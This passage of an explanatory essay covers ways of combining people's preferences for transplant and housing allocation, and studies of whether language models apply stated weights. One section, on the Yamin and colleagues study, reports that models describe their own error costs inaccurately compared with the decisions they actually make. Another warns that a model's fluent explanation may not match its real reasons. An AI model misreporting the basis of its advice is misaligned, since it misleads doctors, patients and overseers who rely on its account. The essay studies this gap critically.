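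Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the criticism, but observe that it applies broadly to all three value sets they compared and doesn't by itself favor any of them. This is a fair answer for an agency that has to choose between existing sets. However, it doesn't defend averaging on this scale, and a rescaled set could change which treatments look worth their cost. The moral case for treating everyone's healthy years as equal is a stronger defense, but anyone who relies on it has to accept that some people's answers then have more influence. Jakubczyk also regards the choice of scale as normative.

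### Averages, medians, products and votes

A few extreme answers can dominate an average. *Derivation of a South African tariff for the EQ-5D-5L* estimated a separate utility function for each of about 60 people. The average utility of the worst health state was −1.6, but raising every value below −1 to −1 increased the average to 0.05. The median must have been at least 0 even without this cap, because 62% of the respondents considered the state at least as good as being dead, which has a utility of 0.

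The table compares medians with other methods, using Ana and Ben with their original weights and a third person, Cara, who gives life years a weight of 0.7 and equity 0.3. The last row uses the Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice.

| Method | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.60 | R |
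| Utility under the median weights | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | P |
| Product of utilities | 0.063 | 0.027 | 0.216 | R |
| Borda count | 4 | 2 | 3 | P |

The median is hard to manipulate. If Ana exaggerates and claims to care only about life years, the median weight on life years stays at 0.7, while the average rises far enough to bring P level with R. But the median ignores how strongly Ben disagrees. With three attributes, the median weights can even all be zero, which happens if three people each care about a different attribute and nothing else.

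Multiplying utilities removes the problem of units, because tripling Ana's scale triples every product without changing their order. It also penalizes any policy that leaves one person with very little. But the zero of each scale matters, since adding a constant to people's utilities can change which policy ranks first. Bargaining theory usually sets the zero at what people would get if they reached no agreement, which for a board might be the existing policy. If anyone gains nothing over that policy, the product is zero, so each person effectively has a veto.

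Voting uses only each person's ranking, so the units and zeros of their utilities don't matter. If the board has to make thousands of decisions, it can use a model fitted to each person's answers to vote on their behalf. But a slight preference for P over R counts as much as a strong preference for R over P, and under the Borda count, losing options can affect the result. Suppose the board adds two policies that score (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.4). Ana, Ben and Cara all rank both below R, yet R now beats P by nine points to eight, because Ben ranks the new policies above P.

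In 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described WeBuildAI, a system that allocated food donations by a vote among models of people's preferences. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organizations that serve people in need. A small number of donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, described by facts such as travel time, local poverty and how recently each had received a donation. The software fitted a model to each participant's choices, and participants could also write their own scoring rules. For each donation, the models ranked the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings into recommendations for the staff.

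Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs. When the researchers replayed past donations, the combined algorithm sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, with similar travel distances. The process also exposed inconsistencies in the staff's own decisions. These results from a real organization are encouraging, but they don't show that voting was the best way to combine the models. Averaging the same participants' utilities might have helped poorer areas just as much.

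### Which compromises people find fair

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared adding utilities with multiplying them by asking people in the US to judge the results. Participants saw three proposals from a health department and chose the "best compromise" between three equally large groups. In one scenario, each proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by a certain dollar amount.

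| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the largest sum of utilities, and proposal three has the largest product. Other scenarios concerned days of waiting, travel time or years of life. Each version of the survey had 102 participants and collected 216 answers to scenarios in which the two methods disagreed. With numbers alone, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product and at most 18% matched the sum. The product also did better than maximizing the utility of the worst-off group or using a sum with a penalty for inequality.

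People understood the task much better with charts. In scenarios where both methods favored the same proposal, 64% to 76% of people with charts chose it, compared with 42% of people without them, which is not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

These results don't refute adding utilities. Participants saw amounts in dollars, days and years rather than utilities, and someone may think the first $50 of savings helps a group more than the next $50. Moore and colleagues note that multiplying the amounts gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms, which grow more slowly as amounts rise. A person could therefore favor proposal three while adding utilities. Asking for a "compromise" may also have led people to look for an even split.

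The two methods also usually agree. In one collection of value judgments that the researchers analyzed, the methods disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%. Disagreements this rare can still affect many people if software makes the decisions.

The researchers gave the same scenarios to language models, replacing some of the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the methods disagreed, OpenAI's GPT-4 favored the product even more strongly than people did. When both methods favored the same proposal, GPT-4 reliably beat guessing in only one of the four versions of the main set of scenarios, the one that described multiplication. In a broader random set, it did so in all four. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its uneven record is weak evidence about current models, but a good test for any model would include these easy cases as well as the disagreements.

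### Who belongs in the group

Careful calculation doesn't fix an average taken over the wrong group. The heart study's average weights came from academic communities, so they don't represent patients. The lung exercise included more of the people involved, and counting its groups equally kept transplant hospital professionals from having almost half the influence. WeBuildAI asked its participants to set each group's share of the vote. On average, they gave the most to the nonprofit's staff, who knew the operation best, and the least to donors.

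Counting everyone equally can leave the people most affected with almost no influence. *Development of a value-based scoring system for the MobQoL-7D* valued states of impaired mobility using samples of the general public and of people with mobility impairments. The lowest value was 0.129 in the public sample and 0.202 in the sample with impairments. If 5% of a survey's participants had impaired mobility, averaging these values with each person counted equally would give 0.133, close to the public's value, while giving the two groups equal weight would give 0.166.

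The people affected by a decision have a claim to more weight for their preferences because they live with the result. But in organ allocation, most of the other people affected are also patients. Giving extra weight to the preferences of people with blood type O, who are hard to match, would disadvantage others who may die waiting. One solution is to give people with a condition more say over how bad it is to live with, but not over how to divide organs.

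Voting also puts minorities at risk when the same people lose repeatedly. If a third of stakeholders put equity first and the rest always put life years first, majority voting on each allocation would give that third no influence, however many decisions there were. Averaging utilities would give them partial influence, and a guaranteed minimum transplant rate for a disadvantaged group would protect that group whatever the majority wanted.

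A board doesn't always need to agree on each person's exact share of influence. With Ana's and Ben's original weights, R ranks first as long as neither of them has more than 62.5% of the total influence, so a board that agrees their views deserve roughly equal weight can choose R.

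## Whether AI advice follows the elicited preferences

Once a transplant board has agreed on the weights in a utility function, ordinary software can compute each recommendation from it, or the board can write the function into a language model's instructions and leave the model to apply it. Developers can also train a language model on the choices people made in a survey, without writing down a function.

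Suppose the board adopts the weights from the first example, under which patient B's longer wait narrowly outweighs patient A's extra years of life. Software that applies these weights will recommend B every time, and anyone can check the sum by hand. A language model given the weights in its instructions may do the same sum, but it may also be influenced by something in the records that the board gave no weight, such as B's drinking. If a model is trained on people's choices instead, nobody can look up how much weight it gives a year of waiting, and the board can find out only by testing it on many pairs of patients.

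Zilberstein and colleagues' heart policy is a mixed case, because a neural network picks the patients but a utility function can score the results.

Computing a recommendation requires expressing every relevant fact as a number, but medical records are full of text. A language model could read the records and leave the calculation to other software. Khanna (2026), in *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, describes experiments that support this approach. When language models had to divide goods among several people, they rarely produced perfectly equal divisions, but they often chose such divisions from a ready-made list. Newer models calculate better, so the main reason to keep the calculation separate now is that people can check it.

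### What language models choose on their own

A model given no utility function still makes trade-offs. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared nine models with people who had answered the same questions in earlier studies. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two from DeepSeek.

One experiment used 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking and number of dependents. Nine pairs differed in one attribute and five in several. When only age or only drinking differed, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. When only dependents differed, GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models also matched most people by favoring the patient with more, but they stopped matching people's choices when age and drinking differed too. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, favored the patient with fewer dependents.

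Another experiment used the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' kidney exchange study. Every model agreed with people on the top two and bottom two profiles. For the profiles in between, people gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models gave more weight to drinking. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People followed neither rule strictly. A board that tested these models on one attribute at a time could easily have missed how they differed from people.

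The models also differed from people on the kidney scenarios that Boerstler and colleagues designed to be controversial. They gave more weight than people did to life years gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time. Unlike people, they often did not let dependents or drinking outweigh a patient's serious crimes.

Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, while the models' figures ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. The models' figures seem to measure each model against its own usual choice. If they measured it against most people's choice, Claude 3.5 Haiku's figure would be at least 7% if it had consistently gone against most people on even one pair. The low percentages therefore show that the models were consistent, not that they agreed with people. The models also rarely asked for a coin flip, and replacing that option with "Both patients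 are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* treats this consistency as a failure to represent human disagreement, but whether it is one depends on what the model is for. A model that predicts survey results should reproduce the split. But if a model advising a hospital reproduced it, two identical pairs of patients could get opposite recommendations, which would be unfair to whoever lost. That model could represent the disagreement better by, for instance, telling the doctor that about a sixth of people would choose the other patient.

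These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones behave differently on at least one question. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It tested seven of the 12 both with and without extended reasoning. The models had to allocate a kidney between two patients with the same prospects. Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs before the diagnosis but had since stopped. In an earlier survey, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient and 3.2% gave it to B. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials.

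In a related test, the models rated patients like B about as responsible for their behavior as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale against people's 4.42. But the models rated it more unfair to use that behavior to allocate the kidney, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against people's 3.9. The models also passed over B less often when B had no easy way of knowing the risk (7.5% of trials) than when B had known it (24%), while people's judgments barely changed.

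Hosseini and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier finding that models rarely flip coins. The patients in *Who Gets the Kidney?* differed in age, health and dependents, and the models used those differences to choose between them, whereas here the patients differed only in past behavior. The format also mattered, since random choices fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation.

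A model that won't penalize past drinking may give the better advice. Many of the patients in Dolan and colleagues' discussion groups stopped supporting that penalty after talking it over, and Hosseini and colleagues don't claim that the majority is right. But the model's advice isn't based on a board's decision. If the board decided after hearings that drinking should count a little, the advice might not reflect that, and if the board decided that drinking should count for nothing, the advice would match only by coincidence.

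Models show similar defaults elsewhere in medicine. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models and found that they put justice ahead of other ethical principles, but mostly interpreted it as equal shares rather than priority for those in greatest need. NICE's severity weights give priority to those in greatest need, so a model that defaults to equal shares would need clear instructions before it could advise NICE.

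*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared how 12 models and 25 US-based physicians answered 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. The physicians were divided on 24 of the dilemmas, with no more than 70% choosing the same option. In 82% of those 24, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. Most models' priorities were within the range of the physicians' own, so these results don't make the models unreasonable. But patients who see different doctors encounter different values, and Chandak and colleagues warn that a single model in wide use would instead spread its particular priorities to patients at scale.

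### Ranking people who need housing

Homeless services provide a harder test because researchers can compare a model's priorities with what caseworkers did. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) uses records from St. Louis, where federal policy requires the housing system to consider vulnerability when setting priorities.

Eight models were first asked which household in each of ten pairs should get transitional housing, a longer and more intensive form of help than emergency shelter. Given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight tended to choose the lower-risk household. This is a coherent way to pursue good outcomes, but it is the opposite of prioritizing the most vulnerable households.

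Next, the researchers had two small models rank 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people by comparing them in pairs. They ran the models on their own computers to keep the records private. When the same model ranked the same records twice, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means identical order. The rankings' correlations with the city's official vulnerability scores were close to zero, and one model's were negative for all three groups on the main questionnaire.

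The researchers compared the rankings with caseworkers' decisions by calculating how often a household that received intensive housing help ranked above one that didn't. A random order would score 0.50.

| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official vulnerability score | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B, two runs | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 7B, two runs | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

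For single adults, the official score was the best predictor, but it had an advantage because caseworkers are supposed to consult it. For families and young people, nothing predicted much, perhaps because housing went to whoever was waiting when a suitable place opened up. The models were tiny by current standards, so the study is weak evidence about what a leading model would do, but better evidence about what an agency might get if privacy rules limited it to a small model on its own machines.

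Such an agency can at least check a model for contradictions. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend counting circles, in which a model puts household K above L, L above M, and M above K. If *T* is the number of circles and $T_{\max}$ the largest number possible, the coefficient of consistency is

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

Five households form ten groups of three. At most five of these groups can be circles, so a single circle gives 0.8. The agency should also run the ranking twice and compare the results, because a model can do well on one check and badly on the other. Of three small models, Llama 3 had the fewest circles on all four sets of records. Qwen 2.5 gave the most similar rankings from run to run but had the most circles on three of the four sets.

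Ranking options by a utility function always passes both checks, but so does ranking them alphabetically. An agency that wants a model to follow its priorities therefore also has to compare the model's choices with those priorities.

### Training a model on people's choices

*Who Gets the Kidney?* also tried to bring models' choices closer to people's by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on new examples. The study trained four open models on 30 of each person's 40 choices in McElfresh and colleagues' survey, for a total of 3,960 training choices, and tested them on the other ten.

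The best of the four models, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58.0% of the test choices before training and 76.7% after it. When people could also ask for a coin flip, training raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 65.8%. Training also made the models' treatment of drinking and dependents much more like people's, and the models began selecting coin flips, which none had done before.

A few thousand answers therefore improved the language model's predictions considerably, but a much simpler program could have learned from them equally well. A decision tree fitted to the same data scored 77.6%, or 64.4% with coin flips, so predicting choices between patients described by three numbers doesn't require a language model.

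The trained models also matched people's indecision poorly. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the coin flips that people asked for. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the models were given information about the two patients but not about the person answering.

Another drawback for a public body is that training on choices copies everything that influenced them, including attributes the board would have excluded. If the board decides that drinking shouldn't count, an analyst can set its weight in a utility function to zero in seconds. With a fine-tuned model, someone has to change the examples, retrain the model, and test whether drinking still affects its advice.

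### Telling a model what errors cost

Instructions are easier to change than training, but they only help if the model follows them. The most careful tests of whether models do so involve medical decisions under uncertainty, where the values at stake are judgments about how much worse one kind of mistake is than another.

Suppose failing to refer an emergency is *c* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and the probability of an emergency is *p*. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of *cp*, and referring them has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Referral is better when

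$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

At *c* = 1 the threshold is 50%, at *c* = 5 it is about 17%, and at *c* = 10 about 9%. The formula can also be used to infer *c* from a model's referrals. A model that refers patients at 20% but not at 15% behaves as if *c* were between 4 and 5.7, regardless of its stated priorities.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to four diagnosis tasks, including heart disease and fever in children. They asked each language model for the probability of illness and, separately, whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. They then used a logit model to fit the costs that best explained the decisions, and compared these with the costs each language model reported.

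| Model | Decisions matching reported costs | Decisions matching inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24–28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32–41% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55–60% | 61% |

The inferred costs were bound to match the models' decisions well, since the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. The reported costs matched poorly. Picking at random among the three possible decisions would match a third of them, and the costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer. All the models tended to report a higher cost for missing an illness than their decisions implied. A doctor who asks a model to explain its priorities may therefore get an answer that doesn't match its advice.

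The researchers also told the models which costs to use. The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but they often undershot or overshot the target, and in a minority of cases they moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning came close to the target more often than the others. Adding a fact to the question, the probability of illness, also changed the models' apparent values. They deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly, although nobody had mentioned its cost.

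Newer models did better on a simpler problem. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,248 case descriptions and had them decide whether to send each patient to an emergency department. They asked the models to apply cost ratios from 0.1 to 100. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning switched on followed the ratios closely over most of that range. Claude Fable 5 adjusted its decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Some models that were smaller or had reasoning switched off hardly adjusted their decisions.

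The study followed up on an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, recognized only 48% of clear emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked cases well by urgency, so Yamin and colleagues attribute much of the failure to an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it recognized many more emergencies without referring more of the other patients. The preference can't be the whole explanation, because the service recognized fewer emergencies than the model's probabilities should have allowed, and the researchers could not reproduce the service's exact setup.

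Following one ratio is much easier than following eight weights, and neither study tested anything like a full utility function for kidney allocation. A board could run its own test by giving the model the agreed weights, asking for its recommendations on a few hundred pairs of patients, fitting weights to those recommendations as if the model were a survey respondent, and comparing the fitted weights with the agreed ones.

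The test should use the same task as the real advice. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The functions predicted 94% of further choices. But when the researchers offered a highly ranked outcome as the prize for good writing, the models' writing beat what they wrote for a low-ranked prize only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. This result is reassuring because the models didn't work harder for outcomes they ranked highly, but it also means that choices in a questionnaire are a poor guide to what a model does elsewhere.

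### Advice when the weights are uncertain

Even software that applies a utility function perfectly can give misleading advice if it hides how uncertain the weights are. Suppose an official has to choose between two options with scores on two attributes. Option X scores (8, 3) and option Y scores (5, 7). If the first attribute has weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, X is better when

$$8w + 3(1-w) > 5w + 7(1-w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57.$$

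The official's answers in the interview put *w* between 0.50 and 0.65.

| Weight on the first attribute | X | Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 6.00 | Y |
| 0.575 (midpoint) | 5.875 | 5.850 | X, barely |
| 0.65 | 6.25 | 5.70 | X |

A program that used only the midpoint would recommend X, and the official couldn't tell that X led by only 0.025 points. Minimax regret also favors X, since the official could lose at most 0.50 points by choosing X and 0.55 by choosing Y. Minimax regret is a reasonable way to break a near tie, but the program shouldn't present the result as a finding about what the official wants.

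Sound advice would include the recommendation, the weights behind it, and the range of weights over which it holds. Here it might read: "X is better if you give the first attribute more than 57% of the weight. Your answers put it between 50% and 65%, so they don't settle the choice." If the range had been 60% to 75%, the program could have recommended X unconditionally.

The next step is to ask a question with a cut point at 4/7. X leads by 3 on the first attribute and Y leads by 4 on the second, so the most direct question with that cut point is whether the official prefers X or Y. The official can learn from the utility function exactly what the choice depends on, but has to make the choice without further help from it.

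Advice needs to account for uncertainty in the facts as well as in the weights. If X's first score were 7 instead of 8, the threshold would rise to 2/3, and Y would be better over the whole range of weights. In heart allocation, predicted life years are probably less certain than the weights, so advice that showed a range for the weights but a single figure for life years would still be overconfident.

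For a board, the program can report how many members' utility functions rank each option highest or, as with Ana and Ben, how much influence one side would need to change the result.

A language model can explain all this in plain words and answer questions about it, but the figures should come from the calculation. Yamin and colleagues' results on reported costs are a good reason not to let a model describe its own weights.

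### How people respond, and who answers for the decision

People may ignore advice, follow it too readily or change their views because of it. In the most relevant experiment, Kube and colleagues (2022) asked 458 people online which of two homeless households should get the more intensive help. Some saw only basic facts about the households, and others also saw a computer's prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again. Pokharel and colleagues describe this experiment and partly repeat it with language models.

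People who saw the predictions divided more clearly into two camps, one favoring the household at higher risk and the other the household likely to do better. The predictions may simply have let many of them act on a view they already had. But seeing predictions also moved undecided people toward favoring good outcomes, and when people predicted outcomes themselves, about a third of them switched away from favoring the vulnerable.

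A prediction without a recommendation was enough to shift what these people seemed to value, probably by drawing their attention to what housing achieves and away from need. This lends some support to the worry that a tool will influence the preferences its users report when an agency next asks for them. Staff could guard against this by recording their own choice before they see the advice. However, these were online volunteers making ten choices, and the experiment doesn't show whether the shift would last or whether experienced caseworkers would be as easily influenced.

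Pokharel and colleagues cite research in which child welfare workers rejected AI recommendations that didn't fit the family in front of them, despite pressure to comply. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* cites several studies in which people judged moral advice from language models to be more balanced or empathetic than advice from humans. Hosseini and colleagues warn that when a model's output affirms that a patient was responsible for an illness, a doctor may wrongly assume that its recommendation takes this into account.

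Most of the policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep a person in charge, which helps only if that person can tell what the advice depends on. Suppose patient A dies waiting, and A's family asks the hospital why patient B got the kidney. If software computed the recommendation, the hospital can show them that B's longer wait outweighed A's extra predicted life years under the weights the board adopted. The family can dispute the weights with the board or the predictions with whoever supplied them, and they can ask the doctor why nobody made an exception.

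If the recommendation came from a language model with no stated weights, the doctor who signed it would still be responsible for the trade-off, even though nobody at the hospital had chosen it or could describe it. The model could produce a fluent explanation for the family, but the hospital couldn't be sure that the explanation matched the reasons for the choice.

A doctor's responsibility for the decision can also become a formality when the software works well. A doctor who has a minute to respond to each offer, and must justify departing from the list but never following it, will mostly follow it. The hospital could require a short reason in both cases and review a sample of the decisions, including some where the doctor followed the advice and the weights didn't determine the choice.
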